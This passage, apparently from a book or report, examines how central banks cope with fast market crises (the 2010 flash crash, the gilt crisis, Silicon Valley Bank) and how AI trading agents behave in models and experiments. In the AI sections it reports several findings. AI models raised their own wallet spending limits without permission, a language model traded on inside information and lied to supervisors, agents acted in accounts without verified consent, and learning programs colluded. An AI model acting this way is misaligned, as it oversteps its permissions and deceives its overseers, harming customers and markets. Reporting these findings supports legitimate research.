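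It is much harder to detect a central bank avoiding a rate rise to protect markets than to detect a rescue. The best evidence would be minutes showing that officials agreed inflation was high enough to justify raising rates, but held back because they feared for heavily indebted investors. Without such records, a central bank that held back out of fear can look the same as one that misjudged inflation.

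### Reforms, and the borrowing that worries officials in 2026

In March 2023 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. In January 2025 the Bank opened a facility that can lend directly to pension funds, insurers and LDI funds against gilts. A fund that needs cash for a few weeks can now borrow it instead of selling gilts, but this will not help a fund that already has too much debt.

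The Bank is also considering minimum collateral for gilt repo and wider use of clearing houses, which stand between borrower and lender and collect deposits from both. EconoTimes' *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market* (2026) reports that it plans to set out its preferred measures in the first half of 2027. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund industry warns BoE repo reforms could increase market stress* reports hedge funds' warnings that such rules could make a crisis worse. Sudden demands for collateral helped cause the sales of 2020 and 2022, but a minimum that applies in calm times would limit borrowing before a crisis, so funds would have less to sell. In the United States, a rule that sends Treasury trades through clearing houses was due to take effect by 31 December 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Calls grow for Fed to establish emergency facility for hedge fund basis trades*.

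Kashyap and Stein want the Fed to hedge its bond purchases. When hedge funds abandon the basis trade, they sell Treasuries and buy back futures, so the Fed could buy the Treasuries and sell futures. If interest rates then rose, its gain on the futures would roughly offset its loss on the bonds. The purchases would not push down long-term rates in general, so the Fed could calm the market while raising its policy rate to fight inflation. This would separate market rescues from monetary policy better than a promise to sell the bonds later. It would also directly help hedge funds. To limit the moral hazard, they suggest that the Fed step in only after the gap between bond and futures prices has become extreme, so that the funds lose money first.

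Hedge funds held about $2 trillion of Treasuries at the end of 2025, a record 7 per cent of the roughly $30 trillion market, according to the trade article *Bank of England’s Breeden Warned Hedge Funds’ Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover* (2026). The article also cites an IMF estimate that hedge funds' gross assets grew from about $4 trillion in 2013 to $13 trillion by early 2026. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England worries that funds trading in several countries will spread a shock from one bond market to another.

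France provided a small test in autumn 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that hedge funds cutting their debts probably added to a rise in French yields, but that the rise had little effect on other markets, including gilts. Hedge funds' borrowing was still historically high, though their net repo borrowing had fallen somewhat since July. The Bank is also concerned about the complex, opaque ways companies are financing AI investment. So far, none of this borrowing has stopped central banks from tightening, as their rate rises in September 2026 showed.

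### The five questions

Neither central bank could run out of its own currency, but the Bank of England lacked other tools it needed. It had never bought index-linked gilts, and during the crisis its staff had to build a system to buy them. It also had no facility for lending directly to pension funds.

In 1992 the British government stopped defending the pound because continuing would have done too much harm. Central banks made a similar judgement in 2020 and 2022, when they bought bonds because a market collapse would have done more harm than the purchases.

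In 2018 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee drew attention to borrowing by LDI funds, but the Bank announced its purchases only late on the morning when managers expected the funds to start closing down. The Fed announced its purchases two days after the worst day for Treasury trading, and took another eight days to remove the limit on them.

The Bank had underestimated how far yields could move. In 2018 it checked whether large pension schemes could meet demands for cash on their derivatives if yields rose by 1 percentage point. That looked cautious because the largest daily rise on record was 0.29 points, but in September 2022 the 30-year yield rose by 1.6 points within days. Cunliffe later confirmed to MPs that the Bank had not run stress tests on LDI funds.

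Much of the risky borrowing had moved beyond the Bank's supervision. Wilkins (2024) notes that British banks' deposits stayed fairly stable through the same rise in yields that put LDI funds under stress. The Bank regulated the banks that lent to LDI funds but not the funds themselves, many of which were based in Ireland. The funds still needed the Bank to buy their gilts when nobody else would.

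## Markets that move faster than officials can decide

In September 2022 the Bank of England's staff had one night to design a rescue before managers of liability-driven investment (LDI) funds expected to start closing them down. When depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, American officials also had one night, and the bank failed the next morning. Two market shocks, in 2010 and 2014, ended before officials could have met.

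In a very fast market, an authority can have the money and the will to intervene, and understand events correctly, but still be unable to act in time. This differs from the British government's delay in 1992, when it raised interest rates too late despite having had months to do so.

| Event | Time the market took | Time to notice | Time to decide and act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling, September 1992 | Less than 12 hours from the news of Schlesinger's remark to a price below the floor | Hours | 15 hours to the first rate rise, nearly 24 to the announcement of the exit |
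| US shares, May 2010 | About half an hour to fall and largely recover | Minutes | No official decision during the event; new trading halts five weeks later |
| US Treasuries, October 2014 | 11 minutes to fall and largely recover | Minutes | No action during the event; a report nine months later |
| Gilts, September 2022 | Days | Warnings on the first day | Five days from the first warning to the first purchases |
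| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | One day for $42 billion to leave | Hours | Closure the next morning; a guarantee for all depositors two days after that |

### Half an hour in May 2010

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, partly because of Greece's debt crisis. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

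This rule treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900. If high-speed firms then pass each contract among themselves four more times, turnover rises to 50,000 and the program sells 4,500, although no more investors want to buy. Similarly, in 14 seconds that afternoon, high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

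At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers halted trading for five seconds, under a rule meant to stop a chain of sales from driving the price down. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon rose. But many firms had switched off their trading programs in the market for individual shares, where some trades went through at a cent and others at $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 pm. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those before the crash.

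Regulators took much longer to explain the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May, the full findings to 30 September and the recommendations to February 2011. The preliminary report drew attention to a firm that sold without buying between 2:32 and 2:51 pm, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The futures exchange objected that the firm's sales were less than 9 per cent of trading while its program ran. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders on the day of the crash that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

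### Eleven minutes in the Treasury market

The swing of 15 October 2014 affected the yield on ten-year Treasuries, which influences the cost of American mortgages and much other borrowing. Staff of the U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies later reconstructed the morning from trading records. At 8:30 am, retail sales figures came out slightly weaker than expected. A surprise of that size would normally have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but the yield fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes.

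The stranger move came an hour later, without any news. The yield fell from 2.02 per cent at 9:33:19 to 1.86 per cent at 9:39:39, then rose back to 1.99 per cent by 9:44:35. An investor holding $100 million of these bonds would have gained about $1.4 million in six minutes and lost more than $1 million of it in the next five. Since 1998 the yield had moved further within a day only three times, each time after a major policy announcement.

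The investigators found no single cause. Investors who had bet on rising interest rates had been closing their positions, which helps explain the fall earlier in the day, but holdings changed little during the 11 minutes. No unusually large order explained the swing, but the volume of orders waiting to be filled had dropped to about a fifth of its usual level, so ordinary trades moved the price further. Banks had widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time offered few or no Treasuries for sale. High-speed firms kept this gap narrow but offered smaller amounts.

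The Fed did not need to intervene, because the yield recovered by itself. Neither this swing nor the 2010 crash shows that a central bank lost control because markets moved too fast, since both left prices close to where the day's news would have put them. Acting too slowly does more damage when the result is hard to reverse, as when a bank fails.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of technology companies and their investors. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when the Fed raised interest rates in 2022. By the end of that year, the bank had about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were uninsured.

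After markets closed on Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Venture capital investors told the companies they backed to move their money. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and they asked to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. Washington Mutual, a much larger bank, lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days in 2008.

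The Fed could have created enough dollars to pay every depositor, but it lends against collateral. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged little to the Fed in advance and had not tested its borrowing arrangements in 2022. It could not move the bonds it held at other institutions to the Fed quickly enough, and it ended Thursday almost $1 billion overdrawn. California's bank regulator closed it on Friday morning.

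On Sunday evening the authorities promised to protect all depositors, insured or not. By law this required two-thirds majorities on the boards of the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the approval of the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president first. They acted remarkably quickly, but they were fortunate that the run came just before a weekend, when the banks were closed.

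### Trading halts

If officials have no time to decide during a crisis, they can decide beforehand what should happen. A circuit breaker, for example, is a rule that halts trading automatically after a large price move. American exchanges adopted them for the whole share market after the crash of October 1987. If the S&P 500 now falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent the market closes for the day.

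A separate rule, introduced after the 2010 crash, covers individual shares. Each share must trade within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

A halt gives traders time to check whether any news justifies the new price, and lets those who switched off their programs return. This helps most when a price has fallen because buyers were briefly absent, as in the futures market in 2010, but it does little when investors have good reason to sell. The 7 per cent rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, and on one of them, 16 March, the S&P 500 still finished 12 per cent down.

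Halts can also do harm, because traders who fear being locked in may sell early, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund must sell £100 million of shares by the evening to repay a loan. If the market is down 4.5 per cent and will close when the fall reaches 5 per cent, the fund cannot risk spreading its sales over the afternoon. When many funds sell at once for this reason, their sales cause the halt.

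China in January 2016 looks like an example. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after the main share index fell 5 per cent and closed the market after it fell 7 per cent. The index triggered both halts on the rule's first day, 4 January. On 7 January it hit the 7 per cent limit within a couple of minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, on its fourth trading day. Investors were also worried about China's economy and its falling currency, so some of the selling would have happened anyway.

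American money market funds, which invest in short-term debt, provide clearer evidence of a magnet effect, in which investors rush to get out before a restriction takes effect. From 2016 many of these funds could block withdrawals or charge a fee if their easily sold assets fell below 30 per cent of the total. In March 2020 investors withdrew more from funds that were closer to this limit, and in 2023 regulators abolished the link between the limit and the restrictions. But an industry group studied the share market halts of March 2020 and found little sign of a magnet effect. The difference may be that a 15-minute halt does most investors little harm, whereas losing access to cash for days can ruin them.

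A halt in one market can also cause confusion in another. On 24 August 2015, the trading-halt rule for individual shares caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Traders could not value funds that owned halted shares, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. The Treasury market was exposed to a similar problem in 2014, when circuit breakers covered futures but not the bonds themselves. Prices in the two markets followed each other within about five milliseconds, so a halt in futures alone would probably have pushed trading into bonds.

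### Standing loans and deposit insurance

The standing lending facility that forms the ceiling of an interest rate corridor can also help a bank survive a run, because its terms are set in advance. The Fed's version, the discount window, lends somewhat less than the collateral is worth, and it can make the loan within minutes if the bank has already pledged the collateral.

Mervyn King proposed in 2016 that banks should always pledge enough collateral to cover every deposit that could leave quickly. Suppose a bank has $60 billion of such deposits and $15 billion in settlement balances. It pledges loans worth $75 billion, and the central bank agrees in advance to lend 60 per cent of their value, or $45 billion. The bank can then pay out all $60 billion, however fast depositors withdraw it, without officials having to make an emergency decision.

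There is good evidence that borrowing helps banks survive a run. Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner used payments data to identify 22 American banks that suffered runs in March 2023. Most survived, largely by borrowing and paying more for deposits. But many banks avoid the discount window for fear of looking weak. And an automatic loan to an insolvent bank lets the fastest depositors withdraw all their money, while the losses fall on the deposit insurer or the central bank. This could well have happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

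The Fed also opened a temporary facility that weekend, which lent against bonds at their face value, even if they were worth much less. A bank could borrow $100 million against bonds with that face value, even if they would sell for only $85 million. The facility reassured depositors at other banks, but by January 2024 a bank could borrow from it at about 4.9 per cent and earn 5.4 per cent by depositing the money at the Fed. The Fed then raised the facility's interest rate to end this profit.

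Deposit insurance works before anyone makes a claim, because insured customers have less reason to join a bank run. When a bank fails, the FDIC usually gives them access to their money by the next working day. About 4,000 American banks suspended business in 1933. Federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year, although many of the weakest banks had already closed and the government had made other reforms.

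Insurance also makes depositors less careful about where they put their money. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where regulation was weak. Extending insurance to every large company account would prevent more runs, but it would also give the depositors best able to judge a bank less reason to do so.

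### Control through rules written beforehand

When an event takes minutes, people can control it only through rules written beforehand. These rules work only if their writers foresaw roughly what would happen. In 2010 the circuit breaker for the whole American share market required a fall of at least 10 per cent in the Dow, and after 2:30 pm a fall of that size no longer triggered a halt. The Dow fell about 9 per cent, mostly after 2:30, so the rule did not halt trading. The futures exchange's five-second pause worked better because its designers had considered how one sale can set off another, not just how far prices might fall in a day.

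China's regulators chose when trading should stop but did not anticipate how investors would behave as the market neared that point. The people who designed deposit insurance expected it to protect households, and had no plan for a bank whose customers were nearly all companies with deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit. On the Sunday after Silicon Valley Bank failed, officials had to override that limit themselves.

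They could do so because banks do not normally make large transfers at weekends, a custom that has become an unintended circuit breaker. This weekend pause does not apply to stablecoins. Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, had $3.3 billion of its reserves at Silicon Valley Bank. USDC traded below 88 cents on the Saturday, while officials were still discussing what to do, and recovered after the guarantee. As more money moves at all hours, officials will have fewer pauses in which to correct an unsuitable rule.

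### AI agents and deposit runs

Silicon Valley Bank's customers still had to hear the news and order each transfer themselves. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who led the central bank's review of the failure, warned on 16 November that AI agents could do both (Barr 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). An agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move a customer's money at once. Barr said runs might then "unfold in minutes, overwhelming traditional liquidity management and regulatory intervention timelines" (quoted in Charles 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*).

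Barr also said major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts when the banks could not verify that the customers had agreed. He called for strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do. Such limits need testing, because Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models were able to raise their own spending limits on Circle's cryptocurrency wallets without human permission.

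The warning is a forecast, and no agent-driven bank run has happened yet. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports Barr as saying that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. In the Fed's latest survey, 87 per cent of its contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system, but Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists their concerns as cyberattacks, complex financing and a fall in share prices if AI companies' earnings slow. Crosman's *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as obstacles to a sudden mass withdrawal.

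Depositors' inertia protects banks mainly from withdrawals by households, whose deposits are mostly insured anyway. The companies that ran from Silicon Valley Bank had large uninsured balances and a strong reason to move quickly, so a company that gives an AI agent control of its cash is more likely to contribute to a run than a household that does the same. But an agent could also make a run less likely by spreading a company's cash among banks in insured amounts before any crisis.

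Even without a panic, agents could make deposits less stable by moving money to accounts with better interest rates. A household with $10,000 at 0.4 per cent would earn $360 more a year at 4 per cent, but many people never move their savings. If agents did it for them, banks would have to raise deposit rates soon after the central bank raised its own. That would strengthen the central bank's influence over saving, but it would also make banks more vulnerable to large, sudden withdrawals.

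A bank that had used up its settlement balance and could not borrow more would have to stop paying other banks, no matter how fast the run was. The main effect of AI agents would be to leave less time for the bank to pledge more collateral or for the central bank to decide whether to lend.

### The five questions

The Fed had unlimited dollars to lend in March 2023, but Silicon Valley Bank had not pledged enough collateral to borrow the amount it needed. Once the bank had failed, the authorities were willing to bear a high cost. The FDIC first estimated its loss at about $20 billion, and banks later paid special charges to cover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors.

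The run took a day, but the Fed had much longer to deal with its causes. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Enforcing those findings a year earlier would have helped more than making emergency decisions faster.

Regulators had also misjudged how quickly large depositors could leave. The international liquidity standard, which did not fully apply to Silicon Valley Bank, assumes that companies withdraw up to 40 per cent of ordinary uninsured deposits over 30 days. The bank's customers tried to withdraw about 85 per cent of all deposits in two days.

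Traders partly bypassed one of the safeguards in 2010. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that were falling fast, but other exchanges did not, so orders went to markets with even fewer buyers.

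## How AI traders behave, in theory and in experiments

The trading programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written. An AI agent can find its own way to a goal, so its designers may not know how it will respond to falling prices or to a central bank's announcement. AI agents still make few trading decisions in real markets, and most of the evidence about their behavior comes from mathematical models and simulated markets.

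### How much trading AI does now

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, published a survey of AI use in finance in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of the 105 firms that completed the full survey used AI agents to support people's decisions. Some 46 per cent had agents that could act within preset rules. Only 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents that could start and finish tasks with little human involvement. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within the next year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments.

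The survey counts firms, not money, so one large fund manager with an autonomous agent could matter more than dozens of small firms without one. But JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which are among the largest firms, also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) that relays a *Financial Times* report.

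In June 2026 Breeden said that trading firms used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. Even research can affect prices. If analysts at fifty funds ask the same AI model what a central bank's statement means, the funds may all trade in the same direction, even though people place every order.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee similarly judged in its November 2026 report that AI agents still had a limited role in the functions that matter most to financial stability, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). But it wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The Bank added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

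Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to find someone to trade with (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This warning is compatible with his earlier statement, which was about how firms were using AI in 2025.

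### From trading rules to AI agents

Anyone who had read the rule behind the selling program of May 2010 could have predicted what the program would do. Danielsson and Uthemann note that high-speed trading programs usually have a narrow goal and trade one security or a few closely related ones. An AI agent can pursue a broader goal across many markets and change its strategy as other traders respond. For example, it might learn to anticipate a trading halt and move its sales to a market the halt does not cover.

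Researchers have tested two different technologies as AI traders. A reinforcement learning program tries many trades and gradually shifts towards those that earned the most. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, takes instructions, news and prices as input and generates a decision using patterns learned from text.

Hall's earlier speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), discussed the risks. As a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024) explains, AI trading systems are complex and hard to predict, and an agent whose only goal is profit may collude or destabilise the market. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an experiment in which researchers told a language model to make as much profit as it could while obeying securities law, then gave it inside information. The model traded illegally on the information and lied to its supervisors about it.

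### A model of a market with AI investors

Morris and Shin used a global game to study attacks on a currency peg. Danielsson and Uthemann apply the same method to a whole financial system. After a shock, each investor chooses either to stay or to run, by selling assets or withdrawing money. The strength of the system, *θ*, is the share of investors who would have to run to cause a crisis. An investor who stays pays a cost *c*, such as the cost of financing a position, and receives *b* if there is no crisis. An investor who runs pays and receives nothing.

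As in the original game, an investor at the threshold has no idea what share of the others will run, and so treats every share as equally likely. To that investor, a system of strength *θ* survives with probability *θ*, so staying is worth *θb* − *c* on average. This is zero when *θ* equals *c*/*b*, so systems weaker than that fail and stronger ones survive.

AI may give investors better information about the system's strength. In the model, this makes behaviour near the threshold more extreme but does not move the threshold. Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.5 and investors' estimates can be up to 0.1 too high or too low, with every error equally likely. If the true strength is 0.55, a quarter of investors run and the system survives. If it is 0.45, three-quarters run and the system fails. If the estimates are never wrong by more than 0.01, nobody runs at 0.55 and everybody runs at 0.45. A central bank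 that watches for early withdrawals would then get no warning.

AI systems may also have some of the same information, because many of them learn from the same data and have similar designs. The British survey gives some reason to expect such similarity, since outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35 per cent two years earlier. If public information is precise enough compared with what each investor knows privately, the single threshold disappears. Investors may then all run or all stay at the same level of strength, depending on what they expect of one another. Better private information, however, makes a single threshold more likely. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that the shared part of AI's information will grow faster than the private part, which is plausible but cannot be proved with the model.

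The third change is speed. A person who tries to run may be too slow, and then ends up in the same position as someone who stayed. Let *p* be the chance that a human investor gets out in time, and *μ* the share of investors that are AI systems, which always get out. The formula becomes:

Crisis threshold = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*]

The part in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried to. With *c*/*b* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.6, the results are:

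| AI share of investors (*μ*) | Share who would get out if everyone ran | Crisis threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 per cent | 0.30 |
| Half | 80 per cent | 0.40 |
| All | 100 per cent | 0.50 |

A system with a strength of 0.35 would survive if all investors were human but fail if half of them were AI systems. The AI investors here have the same costs and gains as people, so they are dangerous only because they can leave more reliably. If human investors had phone apps that always got them out in time, *p* would be 1 and the threshold would be 0.50 without any AI. The depositors who ran from Silicon Valley Bank were already closer to that point.

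In this part of the model, neither a central bank nor anyone else lends to investors, buys what they sell or halts trading, so the formula describes the pressure a central bank would face, not whether it would lose. If cheap loans reduced the cost of staying from 0.5 to 0.3 of *b*, the threshold in a market made up entirely of AI investors would fall from 0.50 to 0.30, the same as in the all-human market without help.

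Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to smooth out small disturbances but to make rare crises faster and more severe. Their claim about speed goes beyond the formula, which does not include time. They also argue that AI will be least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis differs from those in the historical data. By then, firms may trust their AI systems after years of good results on routine decisions.

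### Do AI traders follow the herd?

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. They replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Traders acted in turn, eight to a group, and could buy or sell an asset that was worth either 0 or 100. Each saw the earlier trades and a private hint about the value that was right 70 per cent of the time.

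In one version, the price fully reflected earlier trades. It started at 50 and rose to 70 after one purchase. A trader who then received a bad hint should have valued the asset at 50 and sold it. The best strategy was always to follow one's own hint, which the AI traders did in 61 per cent of their decisions and the professionals in 46 per cent.

In the other version, the price moved more slowly because whoever set it was unsure whether there was any news. After two purchases it would be only about 60, but a trader who knew there was news should still have valued the asset at nearly 70, even after a bad hint, so buying with the crowd was the better choice. The AI traders often followed their own hints anyway, which sometimes lost them money. They followed the crowd more often when Hansen and Lee told them when it was profitable, but were still reluctant.

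Across the versions, AI traders followed their hints in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, and the professionals in 46 to 51 per cent. The AI traders ignored their hints and traded on what others had done in 0 to 9 per cent of decisions, compared with around 20 per cent for the professionals. When the AI traders did this, they usually traded against the crowd.

The models' performance depended, however, on what the colours stood for. They did about as well when green stood for a good hint and red for a bad one, but when Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, very few of the models' decisions were rational. The models had apparently learned what people associate with red and green, and these associations outweighed the instructions.

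These results are reassuring about imitation, but AI traders can act alike without imitating each other. The experiment gave each trader a separate hint. If eight traders follow separate hints that are each right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 6 per cent. If they all follow the same hint from one supplier's model, the chance that all eight are wrong is 30 per cent. If that hint was to sell, they would all sell at once, but this would not count as herding under Hansen and Lee's definition.

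### Bubbles in simulated markets

AI traders can also cause trouble by responding to prices. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in another copy of an experiment with people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for the next period, over 50 periods, and earned more the closer their forecasts were. The asset paid 3 per period and the interest rate was 5 per cent, so it was worth 3/0.05, or 60. The agents knew both numbers, but not the formula that set the price:

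Price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is 98, so their mistake looks almost correct. Forecasts that rise each period can therefore push the price up until it reaches a hidden limit on forecasts of 1,000. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. A selection of their results, with six copies of the same model in each market, shows how much the models differed:

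| Agents in the market | Runs | Share of runs with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the original experiment | 6 | 83 per cent | 790 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100 per cent | 913 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100 per cent | 919 |
| o3 | 6 | 100 per cent | 810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40 per cent | 428 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | None | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | None | 60 |

In all, five models formed bubbles at least sometimes. Three forecast the true value or came very close. The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their agents made systematically biased forecasts. Saxena and colleagues suggest that models of middling ability are the most likely to form bubbles. Weaker models do not extend an accelerating trend, and the strongest ones work out what the asset is worth. Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

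A market with different models was much less predictable. Six models, only two of which had formed bubbles on their own, traded together in 50 runs of the same market. About half the runs produced a bubble, sometimes after 25 fairly calm periods. A regulator who had tested each model separately would have found four safe and two unsafe, but could not have predicted from those results how the six would behave together.

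This is partly because the stronger models adapted to the others. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 in a market of its own copies. Among five Qwen3-14B agents, it soon began to predict their forecasts and base its own on those predictions. It earned an average of 536 per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and made the price swings worse. GPT-5 Mini also gave up forecasting 60 but moved more cautiously. It earned only 320 and dampened the swings.

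Gemini's strategy made sense, because an agent earned nothing if its forecast was wrong by more than 7. An agent that forecast the asset's true value of 60 while the price was heading to 900 would have earned nothing. Traders who sold sterling in 1992 faced a similar choice, since their profit depended on what others did as well as on what the pound was worth.

### If capable models think alike

More capable language models may also act more alike, because models that reason well from the same facts should reach the same answer. This similarity could lower risk when their information is accurate and raise it when they share misinformation.

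When AI funds all reach the same view, they can correct a wrong price or make it worse. Suppose a bond worth 100 falls to 95 for no good reason. If ten AI funds all correctly value it at 100, they all buy, and the price recovers. Now suppose a convincing but false report implies that the bond is worth only 80. If three of the funds believe it, the other seven can buy what those three sell. If all ten believe it, no AI fund is left to buy, and the price falls until another buyer steps in, which in a crisis may have to be the central bank.

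The strongest models that Saxena and colleagues tested agreed on the right price when they had accurate figures for the dividend and the interest rate and traded only with copies of themselves. The researchers did not give them false figures, so the danger of shared misinformation remains a conjecture. If it is real, making each AI system more accurate would make mistakes rarer, but more funds would make the same mistake at the same time.

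### Collusion without communication

Traders collude when they cooperate to make more profit than they could by competing. Human traders usually have to communicate to do this, which can leave evidence for regulators. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which reinforcement learning programs had private information about an asset's value. The programs learned to collude even though they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

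Suppose two programs know that an asset priced at 100 is really worth 110, and every 1,000 units they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys about 3,333 units, the price rises to 106.67, and each makes about 11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price rises to 105 and each makes 12,500. But if one program buys 2,500, the other can make about 14,100 by buying 3,750.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which programs can end up trading less aggressively. In the first, a program learns that when it buys too much, the price moves, the other program responds, and both trade aggressively for a while. The extra profit from one large purchase is less than the profit the program loses afterwards. This works only if prices are not too noisy, because the programs must distinguish a rival's large purchase from random trading by others.

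The second way requires no strategy. A program may try a large purchase, lose money because of random price movements, and never try it again. If it gets lucky, it repeats the purchase and eventually learns how much such purchases really earn. It therefore corrects for good luck but not for bad luck. If all the programs learn this way, they all trade timidly and make more money as a group than properly competitive traders would.

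Regulators would find either kind of collusion hard to prosecute, since there is no agreement to discover. It would also make market prices less informative, because traders who hold back put less of what they know into them. Central banks rely on those prices to judge what investors expect of inflation and interest rates, so they would have worse information without any visible crisis.

### Why the results differ

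The experiments rewarded different behaviour, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether AI makes markets safer. Hansen and Lee's traders earned the difference between the price and a true value that the simulation revealed at the end of each round, so ignoring the crowd was usually profitable. The agents in *Machine Spirits* earned money by predicting a price that depended on each other's forecasts, so an agent that ignored the crowd could earn nothing. The colluding programs traded with the same rivals repeatedly, so they had time to learn that restraint was profitable.

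Real markets offer traders all these rewards. A pension fund that will hold a bond for thirty years can ignore a temporary fall in its price, but a hedge fund that has borrowed 99 per cent of the bond's cost cannot, because its lenders will act on today's price. AI traders, like human ones, will probably be steadier in a market of patient investors than in one full of borrowed money.

None of the tested models is among the strongest available in late 2026, and those in Hansen and Lee's study are well over a year old. Breeden cites estimates that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling about every four months by 2024, or eightfold in a year. Newer models may well avoid the mistake with the colours, and should easily work out that an asset is worth 60. But they may not stabilise markets, because Gemini 3 Flash could also work out the asset's value and still made the swings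 worse when this was profitable. They will probably also be better at predicting other traders, including central banks, which are among the participants most worth predicting.

The simulations also left out much of what makes real crises dangerous. Their agents had no lenders or customers who could demand money back, and they traded one asset at a time. The language model experiments copied published studies, which a model might recognise from its training data. A trading firm would also adjust a model for its own purposes before letting it trade, which could change the model's behaviour at least as much as Hansen and Lee's extra instructions did.

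### Project Logos

Central banks are now building their own simulation. In April 2026, the Bank of England said its tests of AI agents would focus on herding, and rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank of England is working on the simulation with the German Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own.

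BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will compare how the two groups divide their money among assets under the same conditions. They also want to see how the language models interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The rule-based managers serve as a baseline, which should let the researchers separate the effect of AI from that of a shock that would have made any manager sell.

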